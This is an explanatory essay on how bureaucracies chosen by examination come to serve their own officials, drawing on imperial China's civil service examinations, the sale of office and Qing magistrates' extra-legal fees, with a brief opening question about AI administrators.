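# How bureaucracies chosen for competence come to serve their own officials, and whether AI administrators would do the same

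## What does it mean for officials to capture the body they serve?

A bureaucracy is a staff of ranked officials who work by rules and written files to carry out the policies of rulers outside and above it. Kamenka (1989), in *What is Bureaucracy and What is its Future?*, gives roughly this as the core meaning of the word. Most modern states, and imperial China long before them, have tried to choose capable officials, often by examination. An examination can show that a candidate understands tax law, but not what he will do with the tax receipts.

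Political thinkers have long asked whether officials whom a state chooses for ability end up serving the state, the public or themselves. The same question applies to an AI administrator, meaning an AI system that makes or carries out official decisions with some discretion, whether or not a human signs them. Suspicion of officials is at least as old as the word "bureaucracy". "Bureau" is French for a desk, and according to the essay *Max Weber*, the people who invented "bureaucracy" wanted to suggest a servant who was trying to become the master.

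In *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that holders of the highest offices should have loyalty to the constitution, administrative capacity, and virtue. When no candidate has all three, he advised considering which quality is scarce. He thought a city should choose a general for skill, because few people have it, and a steward for virtue, because stewardship takes unusual honesty but only knowledge that most people have. But work in a modern revenue office takes both scarce knowledge and unusual honesty, and an exam on tax law tests only the knowledge.

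Competence selection means filling offices by examination, qualification or measured performance instead of birth, purchase or political favour. Its usual historical alternative is patronage, or appointment by personal or party favour. Officeholder interest is whatever officials gain, singly or as a body, from the way they use their office: income, security, status, power, ease, or advantage for kin. Much of this is proper, and governments rely on it when they offer salaries and pensions to attract staff. Capture by officeholders happens when a public body's decisions consistently serve officeholder interest at the expense of the body's assigned purpose. A customs house is captured if no cargo moves until somebody has paid the clerks, but not if one clerk once takes a bribe, though that is still an offence.

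Capture also comes in degrees. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls it weak when the public still does better with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace the whole arrangement. Its closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter), puts this into algebra. Let B be the benefits of a policy, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify keeping the policy. Capture is strong once B − K − C falls below η. The book is about regulation, but the same arithmetic applies to any public office. Suppose an office yields benefits of 100, costs 60 to run, and needs only to break even (η = 0). Its staff can waste or divert up to 40 before the public would be better off without it. Capture can be weak even when officials take a great deal, because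 the label depends on what is left for the public. An office that yields 300 at the same cost could lose 200 and still count as weakly captured.

### Outsiders, incompetents and honest mistakes

Most academic writing on capture is about capture by outsiders. In the founding text, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples comes from the early 1930s, when American railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, the article does not contain the phrase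 "regulatory capture". Readers have nonetheless associated the idea with it ever since.

In the truck case the railroads collect the gain and the officials at most act for them, whereas in capture by officeholders the officials collect it themselves. Economists call both rent-seeking, where rent is income from controlling an office or a permission, beyond what is needed to get the work done. Conybeare (1984) notes in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that much of the modern literature explains bureaucracy through rent-seeking by groups outside the bureau or by people within it.

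The difference is in who benefits. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official steps that a new firm had to complete in 85 countries in 1999. An entrepreneur had to complete 19 procedures over at least 149 business days in Mozambique, but only two procedures over two days in Canada. If Stigler is right, such hurdles benefit existing firms by keeping out competitors. The paper contrasts this with a "tollbooth" view, in which permits exist so that politicians and officials can charge for granting them, even where industry is worse off as a result. In Georgia, the official route took 69 business days and $375 in fees, but a legal advisory firm would complete the process in three days for $610. The work itself evidently did not need 69 days, but the paper does not report where the extra $235 went, so the case is only suggestive evidence for the tollbooth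 view.

A single official's conduct can also involve both kinds of capture. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. If the job was a reward, an outside industry captured the regulator through an official's interest in his or her own career. Carpenter and Moss find such stories plausible but caution that they fall far short of proof.

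Incompetence is a different failure from capture. If a tax office's clerks cannot do arithmetic, it overcharges some people and undercharges others, so the public loses and the clerks gain nothing. Selecting officials for competence is meant to fix this problem. Incompetent officials' errors tend to be scattered rather than consistently in their own favor, but the two failures can be hard to tell apart. An office may be slow because its staff lack skill or because they like an easy day, which is in their own interest.

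An honest mistake about the public good can do as much damage as capture. Djankov and colleagues allow that some poor countries may have copied the business regulations of rich ones with good intentions and bad results, without anyone bending the rules to serve an interest. Cases are harder to classify when officials sincerely believe something that also benefits an industry or themselves. Moss and Carpenter describe "cultural capture", a term they take from a chapter by James Kwak, in which regulators absorb an industry's views until they think that helping the industry is the way to serve the public. Officials could similarly come to believe that what strengthens their department strengthens the country.

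That could be capture or error, depending on whether capture requires intent. Carpenter and Moss count something as regulatory capture only if the industry knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest, and they accept that this strict test will miss some real cases. The definition of capture by officeholders doesn't require intent, because a department can drift toward its own convenience for decades without anyone planning it. Leaving out intent makes capture much easier to allege, so some other part of the proof has to become stricter.

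### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists analyse this as a problem of delegation. A principal, such as an emperor, a parliament or the public, delegates a task to an agent, the official or bureau that carries it out. In modern democracies, citizens delegate to representatives, representatives to a cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. A civil servant may therefore serve citizens badly by faithfully serving a minister whose aims differ from theirs.

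Delegation is risky because the agent knows more than the principal about costs, facts and his own conduct, and the principal cannot cheaply check them. For example, a tax collector might gather 1,200 coins from a district, send 1,000 to the treasury and report a poor harvest. The treasury sees only the 1,000 coins and the report. It could send an inspector, but inspectors cost money, and the inspector is another agent who knows things the treasury does not.

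Gilardi and Braun (2002) describe the relation in the old terms of master and servant. The master needs the servant's work but cannot fully control him, and lacks two kinds of information. When hiring, the master does not know enough about the candidates to be sure of picking the best one. This can lead to what economists call adverse selection, in which the wrong people get the job. Once the servant is at work, the master cannot tell whether he is doing what the master's aims require. This can lead to moral hazard, in which people who were suitable when appointed respond to the wrong incentives afterwards.

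A good examination reduces adverse selection somewhat, but only on ability. It reveals little about candidates' aims unless the examiners find a way to test those too, and candidates have every reason to write what the examiners hope to read. An examination does nothing directly to reduce moral hazard and may make it worse, because a clever collector can mislead more convincingly in a letter about the harvest than a dull one can. Whether this effect is large, and whether the habits and career prospects that come with selection for competence outweigh it, are empirical questions that theory alone does little to settle.

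The two failures call for different remedies. If the wrong people hold office, the principal should screen candidates better. If the incentives are wrong, new people will soon behave like the old ones, so the principal has to change pay, audit, promotion or punishment. The incentives are probably more at fault than the people if misconduct would return within a few years of replacing the entire staff overnight with recruits from the same examination.

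### Whose interest?

The word "officials" is loose, and much confusion comes from failing to separate the interests of individuals, bureaus and officialdom as a whole. An individual official wants income, promotion, a quiet life and perhaps a job for a relative. A bureau has an interest in its budget, jurisdiction and survival, which its managers and staff defend because their own prospects depend on them. Officials as a whole also share interests that belong to no single bureau, such as their pay, their legal privileges and the rules on who may become an official.

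These interests often conflict. Conybeare credits critics of Weber such as Robert Merton and Peter Blau with spotting a fallacy of composition in the belief that a rational structure will produce rational conduct inside it. The behaviour that is best for the organization may not be best for the individual official. An official who takes bribes, for example, enriches himself but endangers his bureau's reputation. Bureaus also compete with one another for money, even though their staffs agree about pensions. Kamenka adds that dividing the work creates loyalties within each sub-division, which needs them to function, but that these loyalties set it against the rest of the organization. A section may also take up the cause of its "clients", the people it deals with, and fight other sections on their behalf without being bribed or told to.

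Kamenka places what he calls bureaucratic societies at the top of the scale. In these, state officials perpetuate themselves in office and confront the population as a privileged ruling class. He includes both the ancient societies in which the state ran production and the communist states of his own day, and describes China after the Han dynasty as highly bureaucratized. He holds that the extent of officials' rule varies along a continuum whose ends hardly any society reaches, and he does not conclude that the emperor or general secretary of a bureaucratic society is a puppet.

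Whether individual officials, a bureau, or officials as a class are serving themselves affects where to look for evidence and which remedies might work. Bribery shows up in trials and audits, a bureau's self-interest in budgets and disputes over jurisdiction, and the interests of officials as a class in tax exemptions and rules about who can become an official. A campaign that jails every bribe-taker may leave officials' collective privileges unchanged.

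### What would count as evidence

Accusations of capture are easy to make. But Engstrom (2013) observes that the standard definition presupposes some idea of the public interest, so any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what policy would have been without it. Carpenter and Moss therefore say that anyone who alleges capture by an industry should do three things: give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry acted intentionally, and strongly enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

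A workable test for capture by officeholders also has three parts: a gain to officials, a loss against the assigned purpose, and a comparison with officials whom the state chose in some other way. The comparison takes the place of intent in Carpenter and Moss's test. Officials always take part in their own decisions, so proving that they acted adds little, and their private intentions mostly can't be established.

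A group's gain from a decision is, on its own, almost no proof of capture. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is bound to find some. For example, existing radio stations stood to benefit when the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band in 1927, and writers commonly attributed the refusal to quiet pressure from them. Moss and Carpenter report that the historical record contains essentially no evidence of such pressure, and that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

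Measuring the loss requires a standard, and "the public interest" is too vague to be one. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. "Assigned purpose" follows the same idea but also covers governments without legislatures, since an emperor's decrees assign tasks too. This standard is imperfect because officials often draft the laws they later administer, so a body can follow its mandate exactly when its own staff wrote that mandate for their comfort.

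Arguments about bureaucracy most often leave out the comparison, and *The Regulation of Entry* shows why it matters. Djankov and colleagues found that countries with heavier rules on starting a business had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, without better products, cleaner air or water, or better health. More representative and more limited governments had lighter rules, even after adjusting for income. Djankov and colleagues concluded that the rules exist because they benefit the regulators. Carpenter and Moss object that the study allows for only good regulation or captured regulation, and then treats highly aggregated data as proof of capture. The study also compares forms of government, and its data do not separate officials who passed an examination from those who owed their posts to a party or a relative. Even if it is right that these rules benefit regulators everywhere,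 it leaves open whether examined officials create fewer of them.

States that adopt examinations tend to differ from other states in many other ways, which makes a fair comparison hard to find. The best evidence would come from one country, and ideally one kind of post, before and after a change in how officials are appointed. Officials chosen by examination may serve themselves heavily, judged against their assigned purpose, and still do so less than the political appointees who would otherwise hold their posts.

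Three sources have shaped most thinking on the subject. Imperial China chose officials by written examination for many centuries and provides the longest record of choosing officials for competence. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of the trained, salaried, rule-bound civil service and its relation to the rulers above it. In a 1971 book, the American economist William Niskanen presented a mathematical model of a bureau whose head tries to get the largest possible budget from the body that funds it.

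## How did imperial China choose its officials, and what did office bring them?

China's civil service examinations began in 607, under the Sui dynasty, and lasted until the Qing court abolished them in 1905. In the early centuries they supplied only a small share of officials, and great families dominated the government. The Song dynasty (960–1279) expanded the examinations, and from then on they were the main way into the political elite, according to *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng, 2011). Emperors had reason to prefer officials chosen by examination, because these men had less to fall back on if dismissed than aristocrats, whose land, followers and family name did not come from the throne. Sng cites the Japanese historian Naito Konan's view that usurpations became extremely rare once examinations had weakened the aristocracy.

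### The three degrees

Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911), almost any man could compete for office. Under the Qing, he started in his home county with the licensing examination, which he could take twice every three years. The county magistrate examined him first, then the prefect, and finally a provincial director of studies who answered directly to the emperor. If he passed all three stages, he became a licentiate (*shengyuan*). This did not qualify him for office, but it let him take the provincial examination, normally held every three years, with extra sittings for events such as an emperor's accession. Passing it made him a provincial graduate (*juren*) and qualified him for a post. The last stage was the national, or metropolitan, examination in Beijing, which conferred the highest degree, *jinshi*. Of the 217 men who earned it in 1761, 173 received posts at or above the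 rank of county magistrate.

Huang (2016), in *Essays in Economic History and Applied Microeconomics*, estimates how many men reached each stage of the examinations in the early nineteenth century. About 5 million, or 4 percent of adult men, had the classical education they needed to compete. Only 1 or 2 percent of candidates passed any one licensing examination, but most tried several times, and about one classically educated man in ten, some 527,000 in all, was a licentiate. There were about 17,000 provincial graduates, of whom 18 percent went on to pass the national examination. That examination produced about 108 *jinshi* a year in a country of more than 380 million people. The number of men who tried and failed is the least certain of these figures, because historians have to infer it from scattered remarks in local gazetteers and imperial edicts.

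Few candidates passed because the court fixed the number of places. Each county had its own quota of licentiates, on average about 17 per examination, and each province had a quota of provincial graduates. The early Ming had no regional quotas at the national level. In 1397 southerners took so many places that northerners protested, and the emperor had the chief examiner executed, although nobody had found evidence of a scandal. The court then divided the places among north, centre and south. The Qing later gave every province its own quota. Huang dates this change to 1702, while *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action* (Xue and Zhang, 2025) dates it to 1712. A candidate from a remote province could now pass with a weaker exam paper than a candidate who failed in the Yangzi delta. The court accepted somewhat lower ability, as measured by the exams, in order to have officials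 from every region.

Candidates mostly wrote essays on the Confucian classics, in a strict literary form. Later sessions of the provincial and national examinations also included policy questions, but examiners usually gave the classical essays more weight. Peng, in *The Myth of Meritocracy*, counted the characters in the set texts and found "human", "heaven" and "virtue" far more often than anything to do with administration. Peng sees the syllabus as a means of control, because an emperor who could not watch distant officials could at least make sure they had spent their youth memorising texts about loyalty and hierarchy. If so, the examiners were trying to select for aims as well as ability, though the word counts are evidence only of what candidates read.

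To prevent favouritism in the provincial and national examinations, clerks covered each candidate's name and copied out his whole script so that examiners could not recognise his handwriting. Several examiners read the copies, and the junior ones recommended scripts to the chief examiners. The Song court began covering names routinely in the 990s and added recopying about twenty years later.

These safeguards protected the marking, but examiners could still help candidates after the results were out. Graduates treated their examiners as teachers and one another as classmates, and they printed alumni directories that they updated as careers advanced. Bai and Jia (2026), in *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged*, followed 24,269 men from 112 national examinations under the Qing. Men with better results were more likely to reach high office, as were men with ties to powerful examiners. The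 two advantages strengthened each other, so the men who rose through connections tended to have good results as well, which made their success look like merit.

### What a degree was worth without a post

Most degree-holders in Qing China never held office. According to *Big Data for the Study of Qing Officialdom*, the government's roster listed about 12,500 regular civil offices. Before 1850 there were around 900,000 living degree-holders, including those who had bought the lowest degree. That was about seventy degree-holders for every office.

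But even the lowest degree, that of licentiate, changed a man's position in his county. It exempted him from the labour service that the state demanded of commoners, and from the payments that later replaced it. Qing degree-holders still owed the land tax by law. A magistrate could not have a licentiate beaten, the ordinary punishment for minor offences, unless the educational authorities first took away his degree. He wore dress that marked his rank, and he could call on the magistrate socially, while commoners had to kneel in the magistrate's court. Higher degrees brought more privileges and the prospect of a post.

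This standing mattered because there was so little government at the local level. Shiue (2025), in *Social Mobility in the Long Run*, describes a state that taxed lightly and left public works and services to local governments and clan leaders. Somebody had to repair dykes, settle boundary quarrels and explain failed harvests to the magistrate, and a degree gave a man the standing to do so. Shiue calls the result a partnership between the central state and local elites, in which the elites supported the state in return for income and status.

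Degree-holders therefore shared an interest, independent of any particular office, in the state continuing to honour the degree and exempt its holders. Their exemption left more work for other households. Suppose a county owes 10,000 days of labour and has 1,000 households, so each serves ten days. If 50 households become exempt and the county's obligation stays the same, the other 950 must each serve about ten and a half. The emperor granted the exemption deliberately, as part of the reward for study, so it is not capture by itself. It would become capture if degree-holders used their influence over administration to extend it beyond what he had granted.

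The court and local elites disagreed over degree quotas. Local elites petitioned the emperor to raise the quota for their own county, even though a degree is worth more when few people have one, presumably because they had sons and nephews who wanted degrees. The court usually refused unless they could prove that the existing quota was extremely unreasonable.

Degrees could not be inherited, and Chinese families usually divided their land equally among sons, so a family that produced no new graduates could expect to decline. Huang traced the 668 sons of 300 men who had passed the provincial examination in the Jiangnan region, around the lower Yangzi, in 1870. Only 27 of the sons earned a provincial or national degree. Another 177 got no further than the licensing level, 88 bought a degree, and 376 had none at all. Because so few sons succeeded, even a successful family had to keep paying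 for tutors and years of study, and had reason to educate several boys. Shiue notes that families that had made their money in other ways did the same because the returns were so attractive.

Candidates came to regard the examinations as something the emperor owed them, or at least gave them. Huang quotes the historian Ichisada Miyazaki on the extra examinations, which the court said it held "by imperial grace". Emperors had originally held examinations because they needed officials, but later held some as a kindness to scholars. Huang also cites Bai and Jia (2016), who found that after the dynasty abolished the examinations in 1905, places that had been given more licentiate quotas per head were more likely to take part in revolution. This fits the idea that the examinations had tied local elites to the dynasty, though these places may also have differed in other ways.

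### How open was the competition?

Scholars have disputed since the 1940s whether the examinations brought new people into government. In *Aspects of Social Mobility in China, 1368–1911*, Ping-ti Ho judged that Ming and Qing society probably had more movement up and down than premodern societies usually had. He supported this in *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962) with a count of *jinshi*. Half of them under the Ming, and 37.2 percent under the Qing, had no father, grandfather or great-grandfather who had held office or a degree above the lowest. Excluding those whose forebears held even the lowest degree reduces the Qing figure to 19.1 percent. The Ming figure falls only to 47.5 percent, mostly because for the dynasty's first 150 years holders of the lowest degree who failed to advance could lose it, and the records then show them without one.

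An ordinary man's chance of joining the elite was tiny, which Ho's figures do not show because they measure only how much of the elite was new. Huang studied 1,834 men who passed the provincial examination in Jiangnan in the nineteenth century. About 10 percent had fathers who were provincial or national graduates, and 30 percent had fathers with no degree. These shares make the system look more open than it was, because far more men had fathers with no degree. If each generation had 1,000 graduates, and each graduate had two sons, the 100 graduates with graduate fathers would have come from a pool of 2,000 sons, a success rate of 5 percent. The 300 whose fathers had no degree would have come from a pool of about 13 million, a success rate of roughly 0.002 percent.

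Part of this gap exists because most of those 13 million never studied the classics. Among those who did, Huang puts the chance of success at 0.06 percent for a man whose father had no degree and 0.6 percent for a licentiate's son. These figures depend on assumptions about family size, but in one check the method predicted a success rate of 4.5 percent for the sons of the 1870 graduates, close to the actual 4.0 percent.

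The American historian Robert Hymes raised a different objection in *Statesmen and Gentlemen* (1986), a study of the Song elite. Counting only direct ancestors makes a candidate look like a newcomer if his father and grandfather had achieved nothing, even if he had an uncle in office, a cousin's tutor or a wife from an official family. The largest test of this is *Kin Networks and Exam Degree Attainment in 19th Century China*, in which Campbell, Xue and Wei assembled records of 34,313 degree-holders and 950,927 of their relatives. Many of the apparent newcomers had other senior kin with degrees. Frog in Well's *Passing the Exams* (2025) gives the figures for *jinshi*, of whom only 28.4 percent reported no relative with a degree and 32.9 percent reported ten or more.

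Some of this is an effect of counting, since a longer list of relatives is more likely to include a distinguished one. The average degree-holder in the records listed about 28 relatives. Around 0.7 percent of adult men held a licentiate's or purchased degree before 1850, so 28 men picked at random would have about an 18 percent chance of including at least one degree-holder, and 60 men about a 34 percent chance. Over 70 percent of *jinshi* had a relative with a degree. Long lists cannot explain most of that, and Hymes's objection seems to hold for the Qing as well as the Song.

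Scholars disagree about how far this undermines Ho. Luo (2022), in *Faking meritocracy in China, 1700-1900*, argues that once grandparents and lineage are counted, the idea that the examinations rewarded merit over status is untenable, and that the system served mainly to align and legitimise the interests of state and elite. Other recent work finds more mobility. Shiue used the genealogies of seven clans in Tongcheng, a county in central China, to follow almost 9,000 pairs of fathers and sons between about 1300 and 1900. A third of the sons of *jinshi* stayed in the top 2 percent of local society, which is high persistence. Yet on average a father's advantage roughly halved in the next generation, and the share that sons kept fell over the centuries from about 0.7 to 0.4. Estimates for parts of nineteenth-century Sweden range from 0.5 to 0.7, and one for occupations in Britain and the United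 States is around 0.25. One county can't represent the whole empire, but on this evidence late imperial China does not look exceptionally closed.

Scholars also disagree about what successful families passed on. Money bought tutors and time, and Huang stresses both these resources and the family tradition of preparing boys for the examinations. According to Shiue, Qin Jiang and James Kung (2020) emphasise "cultural capital", the benefit of having a high-ranking ancestor, over resources in the highest examinations between 1796 and 1905. If Jiang and Kung are right, subsidising poor candidates would have opened the system less than one might expect, because a stipend would not have given them a relative who knew how examiners thought.

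Among provincial graduates, Huang found that a father's status did not predict success in the national examination after allowing for age and provincial ranking as rough measures of ability, though the family's highest status in the past three generations still did. The father's status mattered more when posts were allocated. Graduates whose fathers had held higher office were significantly more likely to obtain higher office themselves, especially beyond entry level. Examiners marked anonymous scripts, but the officials who allocated posts knew who the candidates' fathers were. Huang suspects nepotism, along with the purchase of office.

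### Buying a degree or an office

The Qing state sold both degrees and offices. The most common purchase was student status at the Imperial Academy (*jiansheng*), which, according to a UCSD (2000) guide to the examinations, let a man take the provincial examination without first passing the licensing one. Huang estimates that before 1850 about 356,000 living men had bought it. After the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), the treasury was short of money and cut the price, and the number may have passed 500,000. That figure is based on a conservative guess about how much sales grew.

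Offices cost more and had fewer buyers, but buying one was not rare. Peng collected the backgrounds of 9,380 Qing prefects, who each oversaw several counties. Only 57 percent had entered through the examinations. About 13 percent had paid their way in, with cash, grain, livestock or warships, and 4 percent had qualified through their fathers' rank. Another 23 percent were Manchus, members of the ruling ethnic group, who could bypass the standard examinations. The Qing thus filled the same rank of office partly by competence and partly by purchase, inheritance and ethnic privilege.

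Lawrence Zhang's *Power for a Price* disputes the view of traditional Chinese historians that the sale of office was plain corruption. His evidence includes a list of more than 10,900 purchasers from 1798, according to ICAS's summary of the book. Zhang shows that families with examination success bought degrees for their other sons, and that men with examination degrees often bought offices. By the late eighteenth century a graduate might wait ten or twenty years for a vacancy, according to a passage from Stephen Platt's *Imperial Twilight* in Far Outliers' *Chinese Civil Service System in late 1700s* (2022). Graduates could shorten this wait by paying.

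The emperor chose to raise money by selling offices, and the proceeds went to the treasury, so the sales were not in themselves capture by officeholders. Platt also describes officials who controlled appointments and privately charged qualified candidates for them, and these officials were collecting a rent for themselves. Whether the official sales led to capture depends on how the buyers behaved in office, and the evidence on that is thin. *Sale of Offices, Corruption and Formalization* points out that historians have often seen the French monarchy's sale of offices as a system that basically worked, while they blame the Chinese practice for helping to bring down dynasties. Neither view is based on a comparison between buyers and officials chosen by examination for similar posts.

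*Imperial Education, Subscription System and Official Promotion* (2016) examines Qing officials' careers and finds that buying office helped mainly with promotion to the middle ranks. At the very top, ability, family background and political nepotism may have counted for more. But promotion is a poor measure of conduct, since a corrupt official can rise quickly. No study seems to have compared men who bought office with men who passed the examinations on extortion, tax receipts or the handling of famines. Such a study could start with the prefects, who included both kinds of men, although the many graduates who also paid for office would make the comparison less clear.

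Men who qualified for office by examination, like those who bought their posts, had costs to recover. Their families had often spent heavily on their education, and in Platt's account many of them began their careers deep in debt to the superiors who had charged them for their appointments. Men who bought their posts therefore might not have squeezed their districts any harder.

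## How did Chinese officials turn office to their own ends, and what limited them?

A Qing county magistrate drew a salary of 45 taels of silver a year, a tael being about 37 grams. From the 1720s, official supplements added between several hundred and about 2,000 taels a year. *Fee-Taking, Salary Reform, and the Structure of State Power* (Hickey, 1991) estimates that by the dynasty's last decade even a frugal magistrate in a quiet county needed at least 10,000 taels a year to cover the costs of getting and holding his post. Magistrates made up the difference by charging fees that no statute authorised, and their superiors did the same.

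### Low pay and wide powers

Officials' pay had been poor since the early Ming, whose founder cut taxes to relieve farmers and kept the government small and cheap. He fixed a salary scale in 1392, but according to *High Corruption Income in Ming and Qing China* (Ni and Van, 2005), by the fifteenth century the court paid about half of each salary in goods such as silk, cotton cloth and pepper. By 1434 these goods were worth only 4 percent of what the scale promised. In 1472 the court paid some officials in peas fit only for horses. The Qing conquerors wanted to restore normal life quickly and at first left salaries much as they were.

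The state also gave magistrates too little money to run their offices. Each magistrate needed at least five or six private secretaries and advisers, who cost 500 to 1,000 taels apiece. Magistrates paid them out of fees collected from taxpayers and from people with cases in court.

A magistrate had many chances to collect such fees because he was both tax collector and judge. Beijing set a tax quota for each county but could not track what each household owed. Sng describes several ways to exploit this. A magistrate could add a tiny amount to every household's bill, which was known as "spraying". If 50,000 households each paid an extra tenth of a tael, he would gain 5,000 taels, over a hundred times his salary, and no household would lose enough to make a complaint worthwhile. He could also demand payment in copper coins at a worse rate than the market's. His clerks could reject a farmer's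 silver as impure, ask for more, and share the difference with him. A farmer who wanted to sue would have to start in the magistrate's own court.

Degree-holders' families mostly escaped this treatment, and many also paid less than their share of the land tax. Commoners had to make up the difference and paid two to five times the gentry's rate, according to the historian Chang Chung-li, whom Ni and Van cite. Degrees carried no exemption from this tax, so officials who arranged the lower rate for their own families were engaging in capture.

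In other cases the gentry took the money themselves. *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911* (Deng, 2021) describes a grain tax meant to bring Beijing about 290,000 tonnes of rice a year from eight provinces. The local gentry who collected it took at least 725,000 tonnes more and kept the extra. They also extracted money from officials by blocking shipments and making false accusations. Most of these men held no office, so their gains are not an example of officials serving themselves, although their influence came partly from their degrees.

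### How much could an official take?

Ni and Van use an economic model to estimate the most that officials could have taken from farmers. They assume that a magistrate knows his villagers and controls so many services that he can charge each household almost as much as it can bear. These charges amount to a private "corruption tax", a fraction of whatever farmers have left after the legal tax. He cannot take everything, because farmers can work less on their own land and earn wages elsewhere.

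Let α be labour's share of output, which leaves 1 − α as the share that land contributes. Farmers work their own plots until another day there would bring them no more than a day's wage. It follows that output is proportional to (1 − b) raised to the power α/(1 − α), and the official's income is proportional to

b × (1 − b)^(α/(1 − α)).

The official's income from extortion is largest when his rate, b, equals 1 − α, which is land's share of output. Sharecropping contracts suggest that α was about 0.6 in China, which makes the best rate about 40 percent. If farmers would produce 100 units without extortion, they produce about 72 at a rate of 20 percent, and the official gets 14. At 40 percent they produce 46 and he gets 19. At 60 percent they produce 25 and he gets 15.

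Because land, unlike labour, cannot go elsewhere, the official ends up with what a landlord would have charged in rent. Ni and Van conclude that redistributing land would not have helped farmers much, because officials could have taken the same amount whoever owned it.

The legal penalties gave an official who took bribes little reason to stop at a small one. Taking up to 15 taels for an unlawful favour could bring 70 to 100 blows of the heavy bamboo, which Ni and Van say would have killed most adults. Taking more than 80 taels brought death by strangulation. An official who took 15 taels was therefore already risking his life, and had little more to lose by taking 1,000.

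Ni and Van estimate officials' extra-legal income around 1873. They count only commoners with more than about 2.5 acres, since poorer farmers had no surplus to take. This group made up about 20 percent of commoners, owned 28 percent of the land and, in the model, produced about 23 percent of agricultural output. If officials took 40 percent of what remained after legal tax, they received about 8.5 percent of all agricultural output. Their salaries came to 8 percent of the land tax, which was 5 to 7.5 percent of output, so salaries were only 0.4 to 0.6 percent of output. On these figures, officials' extra-legal income was 14 to 22 times their official income.

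Ni and Van set out to compare extortion in the countryside with the salaries of rural officials, which they put at 60 percent of all salaries, but they mistakenly divide by the whole salary bill. Correcting this raises the ratio of extortion to salaries to between roughly 23 and 36. Their best-known figure is that 22 percent of agricultural output went to 0.4 percent of the population. About 10 of those 22 percentage points are ordinary rent from land that the gentry owned, although Sng cites the whole figure as the extra-legal income of officials.

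Chang had published a similar estimate in 1962, using a different method. Nobody recorded illegal income, but some clans kept schedules of what members in office should contribute to the clan treasury. One clan expected prefects and higher officials to give twice as much as a magistrate, and secretaries and lower officials to give a fifth as much. Chang assumed that contributions reflected incomes. He started from 30,000 taels a year for a magistrate, used the schedules to estimate incomes at other ranks, and multiplied by the number of officials at each rank. The estimated total for around 1880 was about 115 million taels, shared among 23,000 officials, with more than half going to the top 1,700. The legal income of all 23,000 was 6.3 million taels, so the ratio was about 18 to one.

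Chang's total depends heavily on the figure for magistrates, which Hickey says is based on sources from three counties. Liu Yü, a magistrate in Sichuan in the 1860s, wrote that magistrates there received at least 3,000 or 4,000 taels in customary fees, and quite commonly 10,000 or more. If 10,000 was typical, Chang's method would give about 38 million taels in all, or six times legal income.

The two estimates support each other less than Ni and Van think. Ni and Van point to the different methods behind them, but both use Chang's figure for legal salaries, and the corrected ratio from the model no longer matches his so well. The model also gives the most that officials could have taken, while Chang tried to measure what they received. If both estimates are right, officials were taking nearly everything they could, but both may be too high.

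### How much of it was profit?

Magistrates used some of their fees to pay for local government, so it would be wrong to count all of that money as corruption. At the rates Hickey gives, a magistrate's secretaries alone cost between 2,500 and 6,000 taels a year, and he could not have run the county without them.

Magistrates also had to give their superiors presents, for example when a superior had a birthday or took up his post. Liu put the cost at 10,000 to 15,000 taels a year, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of customary fees unless magistrates had large incomes from other sources or Liu exaggerated. The presents still count as officeholder interest, because other officials received them. But they can inflate estimates of how much officials took in total. If a magistrate collects 20,000 taels and passes 10,000 to his superiors, the county has lost 20,000, but adding up every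 official's receipts gives 30,000. Chang's method could double count in this way.

Many men were in debt when they took office, and Liu's account suggests how large those debts could be. Candidates often waited five or six years in the provincial capital for a post, spending 1,000 to 2,000 taels a year, much of it on gifts and banquets for the officials who made appointments. According to an impeachment in 1905, a county post in Shanxi cost a further 3,000 taels.

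In 1909 the Finance Ministry asked officials to report their fees so it could learn what they really earned. It promised not to punish them for past practices and planned to replace the fees it considered legitimate with official pay. In four of the five provinces for which Hickey has figures, prefects and magistrates reported an average income below his minimum of 10,000 taels for a quiet county. A newspaper reported that clerks in the Jiangxi provincial treasurer's office collected at least 200,000 taels a year but declared only 10 or 20 percent.

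Some officials were protecting their profits. Others did not believe the promise of amnesty, or feared that the ministry would seize any revenue they revealed and leave them unable to do their jobs. In Zhili, the province around Beijing, the governor-general proposed separate allowances for an official's public costs, such as secretaries and repairs, and private costs, such as food, servants and horses. This might eventually have shown how much of the fee income was profit, but revolution ended the reform in 1911.

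### Transfers, reviews and censors

The Qing rulers knew that officials took money, and they tried to limit this in several ways. They barred officials from serving in their home provinces, where they would have had relatives to favour, and moved them regularly so that they could not build up a local following. Every three years, a magistrate's superiors reviewed his performance and could reward, fine, demote or dismiss him. The court also had censors to investigate and impeach other officials. It assigned 56 of them to the provinces, or about one for every 27 counties.

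The reviews mostly examined what mattered to the government, so a magistrate got into trouble if he sent in taxes late or short, let court cases pile up, or left murders unsolved. None of this showed how much extra he had charged. He also had to keep the gentry happy, because censors kept in touch with influential local families. Sng finds many cases in the court's records of magistrates who lost rank or office because of "unfavorable public sentiments", and says the gentry had usually pushed them out. The safest people to overcharge were therefore commoners with no way to reach a censor.

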